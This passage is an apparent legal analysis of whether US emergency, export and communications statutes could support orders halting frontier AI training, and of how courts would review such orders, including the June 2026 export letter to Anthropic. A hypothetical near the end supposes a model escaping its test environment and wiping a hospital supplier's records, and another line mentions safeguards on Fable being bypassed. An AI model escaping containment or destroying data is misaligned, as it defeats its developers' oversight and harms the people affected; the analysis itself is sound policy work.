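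Section 101, like most of the Defense Production Act, expires unless Congress renews it. CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported in February that Congress had moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) reports that a stopgap law signed on September 2 funds the government until December 11. An August draft of that law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes an extension of the Act, next to other extensions that run to December 11. Section 101 therefore probably expires on that date too, unless Congress acts again. A pending bill would renew the Act for five years.

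Agencies are acting as though the power will last. *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule dated December 4, sets out the Department of the Interior's procedures for issuing priority and allocation orders under section 101. But the Act lapsed as recently as October and November 2025, so a developer ordered to stop training under section 101 would have good reason to watch for another lapse.

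### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only one of the four statutes that expressly lets the President close a facility. It has separate rules for radio and wire communication.

The radio power is the easier one to invoke. The U.S. Code's *War Powers of President* lets the President use it after he proclaims a national emergency, such as a war, the threat of one, or a public disaster. If he deems it necessary for national security or defense, he may then close "any station for radio communication" and suspend or amend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations."

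The power to close radio stations does not cover data centers. The power over devices is more relevant, because every computer emits some radiation and the Commission has rules that limit the resulting interference. The government could propose amending those rules to forbid certain chips from operating. A court would very likely reject this, because "amend" probably permits only moderate changes, much as "modify" did in the student loan case, and turning a rule about interference into a ban on AI training would be a larger change than that.

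The power over wires comes closer to covering a data center. The President may close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. The Act defines wire communication as the transmission of signals of all kinds by wire or cable, including the facilities and apparatus "incidental to such transmission." In a training cluster, thousands of chips constantly exchange signals through cables, and some developers spread a run over several sites linked by fiber. On a literal reading, the cluster is full of apparatus for sending signals by wire.

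The companies would answer that the Act covers equipment that is incidental to transmission, whereas the transmission in a cluster is incidental to the calculation. If exchanging signals by cable were enough to bring equipment under the Act, the President could close any office with a computer network. The companies' argument is the stronger one. The government could more plausibly close the fiber links between data centers, because those links exist to transmit signals. That would disrupt a training run spread across several sites, but a run inside one building could continue.

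The wire power also has a much narrower trigger, because the President must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's report *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), issued eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, described the bill as granting powers "in time of war or threatened war." Congress enacted the bill the next month. A model that escaped its developers' control inside the United States would be a national emergency but hardly a threat of war. The President would then have the radio power, which does not cover data centers, but not the wire power, which comes nearer to covering them.

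### Property with a foreign interest

IEEPA, the statute behind the tariffs in *Learning Resources*, is more strongly worded. It lets the President "prevent or prohibit" the use of, or dealings in, property in which any foreign country or foreign national has "any interest." The tariff ruling rested on the difference between regulating and taxing, so it leaves the power to prohibit intact.

The best argument for a halt relies on the words "any interest." Frontier developers have raised money from foreign investors, including Gulf sovereign wealth funds. They also have foreign customers, and some rent data centers that are partly foreign-owned. The Treasury Department's sanctions rules generally define an interest in property as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect." If a foreign fund has an indirect interest in a developer's chips, the government could prohibit the developer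 from using them to train a model.

A shareholder ordinarily owns shares in a company, not the company's equipment. If a small foreign shareholding satisfied IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest in property, the President could shut down the domestic operations of nearly every large American company, and the requirement would exclude almost nothing. A court has good reason to reject that reading even before it considers the major questions doctrine. A developer could also weaken the government's case by removing the foreign interest, for example by moving the training run to a data center with American owners.

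IEEPA also requires that the threat come largely from abroad, so a danger that arises from an American model itself would not qualify. The statute therefore suits a halt of a particular foreign-backed project, such as a training run that a foreign state pays for in a data center it partly owns, but not an industry-wide halt.

IEEPA also has an exemption, the Berman Amendment, that stops the President from blocking the import or export of "informational materials." *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, says AI models and their outputs arguably count as such materials. In 2020, federal trial judges relied partly on the exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from using IEEPA to shut down the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. The exemption would matter less in a dispute over training, because training a model inside the United States does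 not send information across a border.

### Exports and foreign staff

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive items abroad. One provision requires the department to set "appropriate controls" on emerging technologies that officials have identified as essential to national security. The word "appropriate" lets the department choose among controls, such as a general regulation or a letter to one company, but the controls must apply to the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the technology. The Act defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country, so that phrase does not cover activity inside the United States.

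A developer exports nothing if it trains a model in Texas with a staff of American citizens and keeps the finished model there. This is the main argument against using this statute for a halt, and it is very strong.

The government's best reply is that the Act also counts as an export the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Frontier laboratories employ many researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. If the department required a license before those researchers could see a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), it could remove part of the staff from a training run. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, but warns that controlling them could shut out the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

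This would slow a laboratory down without stopping it, because the remaining staff could lawfully continue. In a company with enough American researchers, the training run might hardly pause. The department has come closest to regulating training itself when the customer is foreign. In May 2025, it warned that Americans may need a license to help train AI models for companies based in China if they know the models will serve weapons programs or military intelligence.

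The Act also has a catch-all clause that lets officials "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out" its provisions. Hickman and Wildermuth would probably call this a housekeeping clause. Even a court that read it broadly would still require the action to carry out a control on exports, or on one of the few other activities that the Act covers, such as Americans' help with foreign weapons programs.

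ECRA is attractive to the government because it exempts most export control decisions from review under the APA. However, that exemption does not make a domestic training run an export.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The closest the government has come to an AI halt was an order under this statute. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was available only to selected users because of its ability to find security flaws. Fable 5, a limited version of it, had become generally available that week.

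Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that Americans could in theory keep using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concerns. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

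The two sides disagreed about those facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and make it help with a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

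The government did not publish its legal basis at first. Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, thought ECRA was the most likely source (*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, confirmed this. Commerce had used an "is informed" notice, which tells one company privately that it now needs a license for a certain export. It had used such notices before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

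The letter cited the section of ECRA on "appropriate controls" for emerging technology and a regulation on military intelligence, which covers users from a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter was most vulnerable in its reliance on the regulation, because it applied to all foreign nationals, including a British nurse or a Canadian student, and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

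### Whether access is an export

A user of Fable types a question and receives an answer over the internet. The model's weights, design and source code stay on computers that Anthropic uses. As applied to ordinary users, the order was lawful only if letting a foreigner ask the model questions counts as exporting it.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating such access as an export is a considerable stretch. Within the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. In 2016, the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because access alone does not reveal how the technology works. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

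The department's best counterargument concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. If users can copy a model by questioning it, giving them access starts to look like a release. The post responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable program that customers run, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover giving a foreigner that program. This is a good answer, but distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code, and the department could change its rule if it thought so.

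Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology to include information "necessary" for developing or using a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. That could justify a control on dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. He calls the legal authority plausible but doubts that remote use is an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests that many House members did not think existing law went that far.

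The word "appropriate" in the cited provision would not have saved the order. It gave the department discretion over which control to use, and a court would probably have accepted its choice of a private letter over a published rule. But what counts as an "export" is a question of law, and after Loper Bright the judge decides it. The court might even give the department's 2016 explanation some Skidmore weight against its 2026 position.

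No court seems to have addressed that question. On June 23, Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal trial court in Washington, arguing that access to a model is not a release and that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. Anthropic does not appear to have sued over the letter, and both it and the government signaled that they wanted a quick settlement. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, which removed most of the reason for a lawsuit.

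The order covered access to two finished models. Anthropic could still train new ones, although its foreign employees could no longer use these two for their work. The episode is therefore little evidence about a halt, though it does show that the government can act within a day and that a company may comply before anyone has tested the order in court.

The order reached Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its millions of users were foreign. That problem would not apply to training, because a company knows the nationality of the staff on a training run. If the department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from a run, the company could reassign them and continue the run.

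### Licensing without a licensing statute

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licenses.

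The disclaimer covers the development of models as well as their release, so nobody could defend an AI halt by citing the section. But the disclaimer does not forbid a halt, because it limits only what the section authorizes and does not affect any power that Congress has given the Commerce Department elsewhere. The letter to Anthropic therefore conflicted more with the spirit of the executive order than with its terms. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, by the law professor J. Benton Heath, notes that the order invokes no statute and that mandatory permits would need one.

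The system became less voluntary in practice. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, after sharing the partners' names with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August, officials reportedly completed the framework the executive order had called for, but they did not publish it.

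*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress." Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that a President can now reward or punish developers in secret. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the executive order as creating an involuntary approval system in all but name.

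Conner (2026) returns to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law. Conner points out that nobody outside the process knows which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without a published text, a court would struggle even to identify what it was reviewing.

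The release of top models that summer worked much like licensing, but the law did not require a license. A real license requirement makes it illegal to proceed without permission. OpenAI asked first, but it would have broken no known rule by refusing to, though the letter to Anthropic gave it reason to expect trouble if it did. Because OpenAI agreed, there was no order to challenge. The government could likewise ask a developer to postpone a training run, but this approach would work only as long as every developer agreed. A developer that refused could make the government name the statute it was relying on.

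Congress could pass a new law for this purpose. Members have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and a Frontier Act, which Conner describes as early attempts to address some of these problems. He wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional veto. If such a law covered training as well as release, the government would no longer have to argue that ordering chips to sit idle counts as allocating them. If Congress votes such bills down, AI companies will cite that against any halt under an older statute, much as Roberts cited the student loan bills that Congress never passed.

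## How a court would review a halt order

Some of the likeliest AI halt orders fall outside the APA, although most arguments about delegated discretion rest on the assumption that a court would review a halt under it. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron only because it conflicted with section 706 of the APA, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and never addressed the fishermen's constitutional arguments. Roberts likewise presented the passage on delegated discretion as an account of "the role of the reviewing court under the APA." Where the Act does not apply, a court can usually still decide whether Congress granted the power, but it may have no basis for reviewing whether the government used that power sensibly.

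### When the President signs the order

The APA lets people challenge the final action of an "agency," but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not one. In that case, the Commerce Department had assigned military personnel stationed overseas to particular states in the census, which moved one House seat from Massachusetts to Washington State. A trial court found the method arbitrary and capricious. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Commerce Secretary's census report was not final because the President could still revise it. The President's own action was final, but the Court presumed that Congress had not meant the APA to cover him because the statute does not expressly mention him.

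Two years later, the Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) applied the same rule to the closing of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The Secretary of Defense had recommended closing it, an independent commission had agreed after public hearings, and the first President Bush had approved the commission's whole list of 82 closures and realignments. The challengers said the commission had used improper criteria and held closed meetings. The Court held that the APA gave them no claim, because the commission had only made recommendations and the President is not an agency.

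The appeals court had tried to avoid this problem by reasoning that a President who violates a statute also violates the separation of powers, and that courts can always review constitutional violations. Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. He assumed that courts may review some statutory claims against a President without the APA. But the base closure law did not limit the President's reasons for approving or rejecting a list, so the Court had no limit to enforce. Justice Harry Blackmun, concurring in *Dalton*, stressed that a court could still step in if a President added a base to the list without authority.

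According to Kovacs's *Constraining the Statutory President*, an agency that binds the public must give notice, consider comments and explain its decision, and a court can then set the decision aside as arbitrary. The President has none of these duties, even when all his power over the subject comes from a statute. If the Secretary of Commerce orders an AI halt under a power that the President has delegated, an affected company can argue that the Secretary ignored evidence or never considered a milder measure. The company probably can't make those arguments if the President signs the same order on the same evidence.

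Even if the President signed the order, a company could sometimes challenge it by suing the official who carries it out. The steel companies in *Youngstown* sued the Secretary of Commerce, who was running their mills for President Truman. Lower courts have disagreed about whether the APA covers an official carrying out a presidential order. A company would have a better chance under the APA if the President had let the official choose which training runs to stop.

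### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act has its own exemption from the APA. With two exceptions, the functions that officials exercise under the Act's main part "shall not be subject to" sections 553 through 559, which contain most of the APA's procedures, including notice and comment, or sections 701 through 706, which govern judicial review (*Administrative procedure*, 2024).

Section 706 is among them, so neither part of Loper Bright applies directly to an export control. Losing the rule about independent judgment may not matter much, because Roberts described section 706 as codifying a practice that goes back to *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803, and a judge could follow that practice without the statute. Losing the test for arbitrary action would matter more, because that test comes from the APA itself. An exporter with a good argument that the Commerce Department acted carelessly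 may have no way to raise it in court.

A company could reply that the exemption covers only functions exercised "under" the Act, so it does not protect an order that the Act never authorized. That argument is fair in a clear case, such as if the department cited the Act to stop a training run in Texas that involved no foreign person or place. But if courts accepted it in every dispute over a definition, the exemption would have very little effect.

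### What "deems necessary" puts beyond review

The APA withholds review of some decisions even when an agency acts and no statute exempts it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Availability of Judicial Review Regarding Military Base Closures and Realignments* lists two such situations, when a statute precludes review and when the action is "committed to agency discretion by law." *Webster v. Doe*, the case about the dismissed CIA employee, involved the second.

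Doe joined the CIA as a clerk-typist in 1973 and became a covert electronics technician with consistently excellent performance reports. In 1982, he told a security officer that he was homosexual. The CIA decided that this made him a security threat, declined to explain why, and dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that the APA gave him no claim, stressing that the statute allowed dismissal whenever the director "shall deem" it necessary or advisable. Rehnquist contrasted this with a law that allowed dismissal only when it actually was necessary or advisable. Rehnquist thought that a court could not assess the director's decision without cross-examining him about his views on national security. He also relied on the statute's purpose, since an intelligence agency depends on trustworthy staff.

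*Webster* makes it harder to apply Loper Bright to an emergency statute. Wording like "deems necessary" is the clearest sign that Congress gave an official discretion, but it may also put the official's use of that discretion beyond review, and the wording alone cannot settle whether it does. In footnote 6, Roberts cited a statute that depends on the "judgment" of the EPA's head as an example of discretion that courts review for reasonableness. Justice Scalia, dissenting in part from the reasoning in *Webster*, observed that every government decision is subject to some legal limit, starting with the rule that it must serve a public purpose. Courts are therefore likely to confine *Webster* to subjects such as intelligence staffing, where they have other reasons not to review the decision.

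The Supreme Court showed the same deference to a President in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). The immigration law lets the President suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whenever he "finds" that their entry would harm the country's interests. President Trump used it to restrict entry from eight countries, six of them with Muslim majorities. Roberts, writing for five justices, said the provision "exudes deference to the President in every clause." When the challengers argued for a fuller explanation of the findings, Roberts cited *Webster* and called it "questionable" whether the President owed a court any explanation.

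He added that the findings were sufficient in any case. The Department of Homeland Security had assessed the information that every foreign government shared about its travelers. It found 16 countries deficient and another 31 at risk, and diplomats then spent 50 days pressing them to improve. The President's proclamation described this process over twelve pages and stated that it left out some reasons because they were secret. The President had issued his first order on the subject shortly after taking office, before any such review, and a court had blocked it.

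If a President had several agencies study the danger of AI and published their main findings before ordering a halt, a judge would be very reluctant to second-guess him, even if he withheld the classified evidence. But *Hawaii* would help him only with his findings. The immigration law in that case lets the President "suspend the entry" of foreigners, which is what the travel ban did. None of the emergency statutes lets anyone suspend AI training, so a company could accept every finding about the danger and still argue that Congress had not granted the power to order a halt.

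### Claims that survive outside the APA

A company that cannot use the APA can still claim that the official acted beyond the statute. It is unclear how much leeway a court would then give the official's reading of the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims against agencies to cases where the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. A wrong but arguable reading of a word like "export" might survive that test. But in the tariff case, the Court decided for itself what IEEPA meant and did not ask whether the President's reading was obviously wrong. The tariff case is probably the better guide to an industry-wide halt, because it also involved a claim of vast power under an emergency statute. A court might apply the more forgiving test to a modest export control.

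Constitutional claims also remain reviewable. In *Webster*, the Court let Doe pursue his because nothing in the statute showed that Congress meant to bar them. It noted that the trial judge could control the exchange of evidence to protect the CIA's secrets. An AI company could likewise claim that the government was punishing it for its speech, as Anthropic did over the supply chain designation, or had given it no fair chance to respond.

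After *Dalton*, judicial review also depends on whether the President cites a statute. Rehnquist explained that *Youngstown* was a constitutional case because the government had disclaimed any statutory authority for seizing the mills. A halt order that cited no statute would therefore face a constitutional challenge that courts clearly can hear. The government would have good reason to cite even a weak statute, because the claim would then be statutory and the government could argue that Congress left the matter to the President.

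### What counts as an adequate reason

Where the APA does apply, the leading case on reasoned decisionmaking is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which Roberts cited at the end of the passage on delegated discretion. A federal agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It dropped the requirement when it learned that most manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. A decision is also arbitrary if the agency overlooks an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

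The Court applied the test strictly in *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before Loper Bright. The EPA had written a plan to reduce smog that drifts between states, and it based the emission limits on which measures were cost-effective across the group. Commenters warned that states might drop out of the plan because of other lawsuits, and many did. The agency had issued the plan despite the warning, with a provision to keep it in force for whichever states remained, according to Haynes Boone's *Ohio v. EPA*. Five justices put the plan on hold. Gorsuch wrote that the number of states might have made no difference to the limits, but that any explanation for that "does not appear in the final rule," as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA's "Good Neighbor" Emissions-Regulation Plan* (2024) quotes him.

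Eleven months later, the Court was much more lenient toward the agency in *Seven County*, the case about "detailed" environmental statements. A federal agency had approved a new railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, and an appeals court had faulted the agency for not studying the effects of separate projects at either end of the line. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* page. Justice Kavanaugh summed up the courts' role in such cases as "Deference," according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025).

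Roberts, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh joined both majorities, so different justices do not explain the contrast. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the later decision clarified the law, modified it or created new standards. One possible explanation is that *Seven County* applies only to environmental statements, which are reports and forbid nothing. But the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025) highlights a more general passage, in which Kavanaugh wrote that a court reviewing an agency's use of discretion asks only whether the action was "reasonable and reasonably explained." Gorsuch had used the same phrase in *Ohio*. The cases are consistent if courts give agencies wide freedom to decide how far to study a problem but little freedom to ignore an objection that somebody has clearly raised.

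A judge reviewing an AI halt would therefore probably accept the government's technical prediction about a dangerous model if officials had explained it. The foundation notes that *Seven County* also cited an older decision on deference to scientific judgments. The order would be harder to defend if a company had sent the government evidence that a milder measure would work and the order did not address it. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Summer 2025 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2025), a casebook update, describes a "symbiotic relationship" between review for arbitrariness and the duty to answer comments. An emergency order would usually skip the comment period, but companies could still send letters, and a judge would expect officials to have read them.

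If a court rejects an agency's reasons for an order, the agency can issue the same order again with better reasons, as the EPA did after *Michigan*, but it cannot if the court finds that the statute does not authorize the order.

### Three invented orders

A court would review each of the three orders below in the same steps, asking whether a statute grants the agency discretion, what limits it sets on that discretion, whether the order raises a major question, and whether the agency's reasons are adequate.

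| Order | Assumed basis | Step most likely to decide it | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day stop on one company's training run | Commerce, under section 101 of the Defense Production Act | Boundaries: does "allocate" include leaving chips idle? | Government loses, perhaps too late to matter | Moderate |
| Condition on a license to export a model | Commerce, under the Export Control Reform Act | Boundaries: is sending the model abroad an "export"? | Government wins | High |
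| Indefinite stop on all runs above 10^26 operations | Commerce or the President, under section 101 | Major questions doctrine | Government loses | High on the result, lower on the step |

### The 60-day stop

Suppose a model in training breaks out of its test environment and wipes records at a firm that supplies hospitals. The developer's logs show how it happened. Three days later, the Secretary of Commerce orders the developer to stop the training run for 60 days, using the President's delegated power under section 101.

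A court would readily find that section 101 grants discretion, since it refers to what the President considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The government might also argue that *Webster* puts the decision beyond review. That argument would probably fail, because section 101 regulates private industry and contains limits that a court can apply, such as the rule about scarce materials.

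The main difficulty is the limits of the power to "allocate", because the order leaves the chips idle, which is hard to call allocation. The wartime gold mine case was about compensation and did not settle what "allocate" covers, so it is not a direct precedent. Confidence is only moderate because of that gap.

The major questions doctrine would probably not apply to a two-month delay at one company. But the developer might still argue, as the landlords did in the eviction case, that the claimed power has no obvious limit, because the Secretary could idle any factory by the same reasoning. A judge could accept that argument and read "allocate" narrowly without calling the order itself major.

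The reasons for the order would be the strongest part of the government's case. The logs document the incident, and the order affects only the run that caused it. The Secretary would still have to explain why the stop should last 60 days and why cutting the run off from the internet would not be enough.

The Secretary could strengthen the order by assigning the idle chips to repair the flaw that the model had exploited. The dispute would then be about the Secretary's reasons, and the developer would ask whether the repairs needed so much computing power for so long.

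The length of the halt might matter more than any of this, because courts rarely reach a final judgment in 60 days. President Trump's second travel order suspended entry from six countries for 90 days, and it expired before the Supreme Court could rule on it, so the Court vacated the lower courts' decisions as moot. The main dispute over a short halt would be the developer's request for a temporary order blocking it. *Ohio* would help the developer, because compliance costs that a company can never recover may count as irreparable harm, as Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* explains. But a judge also has to weigh the public interest. After a documented attack on a hospital supplier, many judges would hesitate to let the run restart, even if they doubted that the Secretary had the power to stop it.

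### The license condition

In the second case, a company wants to copy a finished model's weights to a data center abroad. The Commerce Department grants a license on the condition that the weights stay encrypted and the company reports everyone who gains access to them. Restricting the export of an existing model is much easier to defend than an AI halt because it is what the statute describes.

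The grant is specific, because Congress told the department to set "appropriate controls" on the export of certain emerging technologies, and license requirements are the usual kind of control. For some sensitive uses, the U.S. Code requires a license even for items otherwise outside the Act's controls. The order also stays within the grant's boundaries, because sending the weights to another country is an export in the ordinary sense. The June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, depended on treating remote access as an export.

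The major questions doctrine is unlikely to apply, because the order concerns one shipment, the department has licensed exports for decades, and Congress wrote the statute for this purpose. The court would hardly consider whether the department's reasons were adequate, because the Act exempts the decision from review under the APA. If the company argued that encryption is pointless or too expensive, the court would probably have no authority to consider the argument. The company would have to claim that the department had acted beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, for instance by imposing the condition because the company had criticized the President.

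The government could still lose if it used the license to control what the company does at home. For example, the department might add a condition that the company not begin training its next model in the United States until officials had tested the current one. That condition would be an AI halt for one company, and it would regulate domestic training rather than the export. The government would argue that the company could avoid the condition by keeping the model in the United States. A court might reject that argument because "appropriate controls" must apply to exports or transfers abroad, but the strict test for claims outside the APA makes the outcome harder to predict.

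### The indefinite stop above 10^26 operations

The third order forbids every training run that uses more than 10^26 operations until further notice. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce issues it under section 101 on the grounds that frontier models in general have become too dangerous.

The grant and the problem with "allocate" are the same as in the first case. This order also has no end date, no single incident behind it and no defense project waiting for the chips. A court could rule against the government on the ordinary meaning of section 101. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would probably prefer that ground, since they relied on IEEPA's ordinary meaning in the tariff case without using the major questions doctrine.

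The other six justices would have little doubt that the question is major, since the order would stop an industry's largest projects for as long as the Secretary chose. No clause in section 101 clearly authorizes that. If the President presented the halt as a way to influence a foreign government, some of the six might not demand clear authorization, but the problem with "allocate" would remain. The government would therefore very probably lose, though it is less certain which ground a majority would choose.

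Even if the order passed those steps, challengers would attack its computing threshold. The figure's earlier use in regulation would help the government. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule since abandoned, used 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A limit on computing power is also easy to apply, because a company can estimate the total before training begins.

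The companies would respond by citing *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a statement that Anthropic published on December 4, 2026. According to the statement, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, counting the later stages of training as well as the first. Many used "considerably less," according to the passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If the Secretary's reason for the halt is that frontier models are dangerous, a rule that would have allowed most of one leading developer's 2026 models does not fit that reason very well.

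The EPA had a similar problem in *Ohio*. It chose its limits based on one assumption about the facts and did not explain why they still made sense when that assumption failed. An order issued after December 4 that relied on the 10^26 threshold without discussing Kaplan's disclosure would be open to the same criticism. The companies could also use Elrod's test for proxies to argue that the threshold misses too many of the runs that worry the Secretary.

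The government could reasonably reply that the statement covers only "most" models. Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest, may have used more, as another LessWrong member, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out. A threshold that caught only the strongest models would still do some good, and agencies may deal with a problem in stages. If the Secretary gave this reasoning in the order and supported it with data from several developers, a court following *Seven County* might well uphold the threshold.

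Keeping the threshold fixed indefinitely would be harder to justify. Epoch AI, a research institute, warns that more and more models will cross any fixed threshold, so regulators must either cope with them all or keep raising it. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the threshold should fall, because developers now need less computing power to reach the frontier. Lowering it to 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would cover far more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed that figure by the end of 2028. An order with no schedule for reviewing the threshold would address neither the growing number of models above it nor the falling amount of computing power needed to reach the frontier.

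Under *State Farm*, a court would also ask whether the Secretary had considered alternatives. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds to decide which models need closer scrutiny, then using evaluations to help decide what to do about them. The Secretary would have to explain why crossing a threshold should instead stop a training run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory would commit not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, and pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. The Secretary could reasonably reject the measure for that reason, but would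 have to say so.

If the President signed the order himself, the companies would largely lose their argument about the threshold, because no court could review his choice of threshold under the APA. They could claim that the threshold was so irrational that it violated due process, but courts almost never accept that claim against economic regulation. They could still argue that section 101 does not authorize the halt, and changing the threshold would not resolve that objection.
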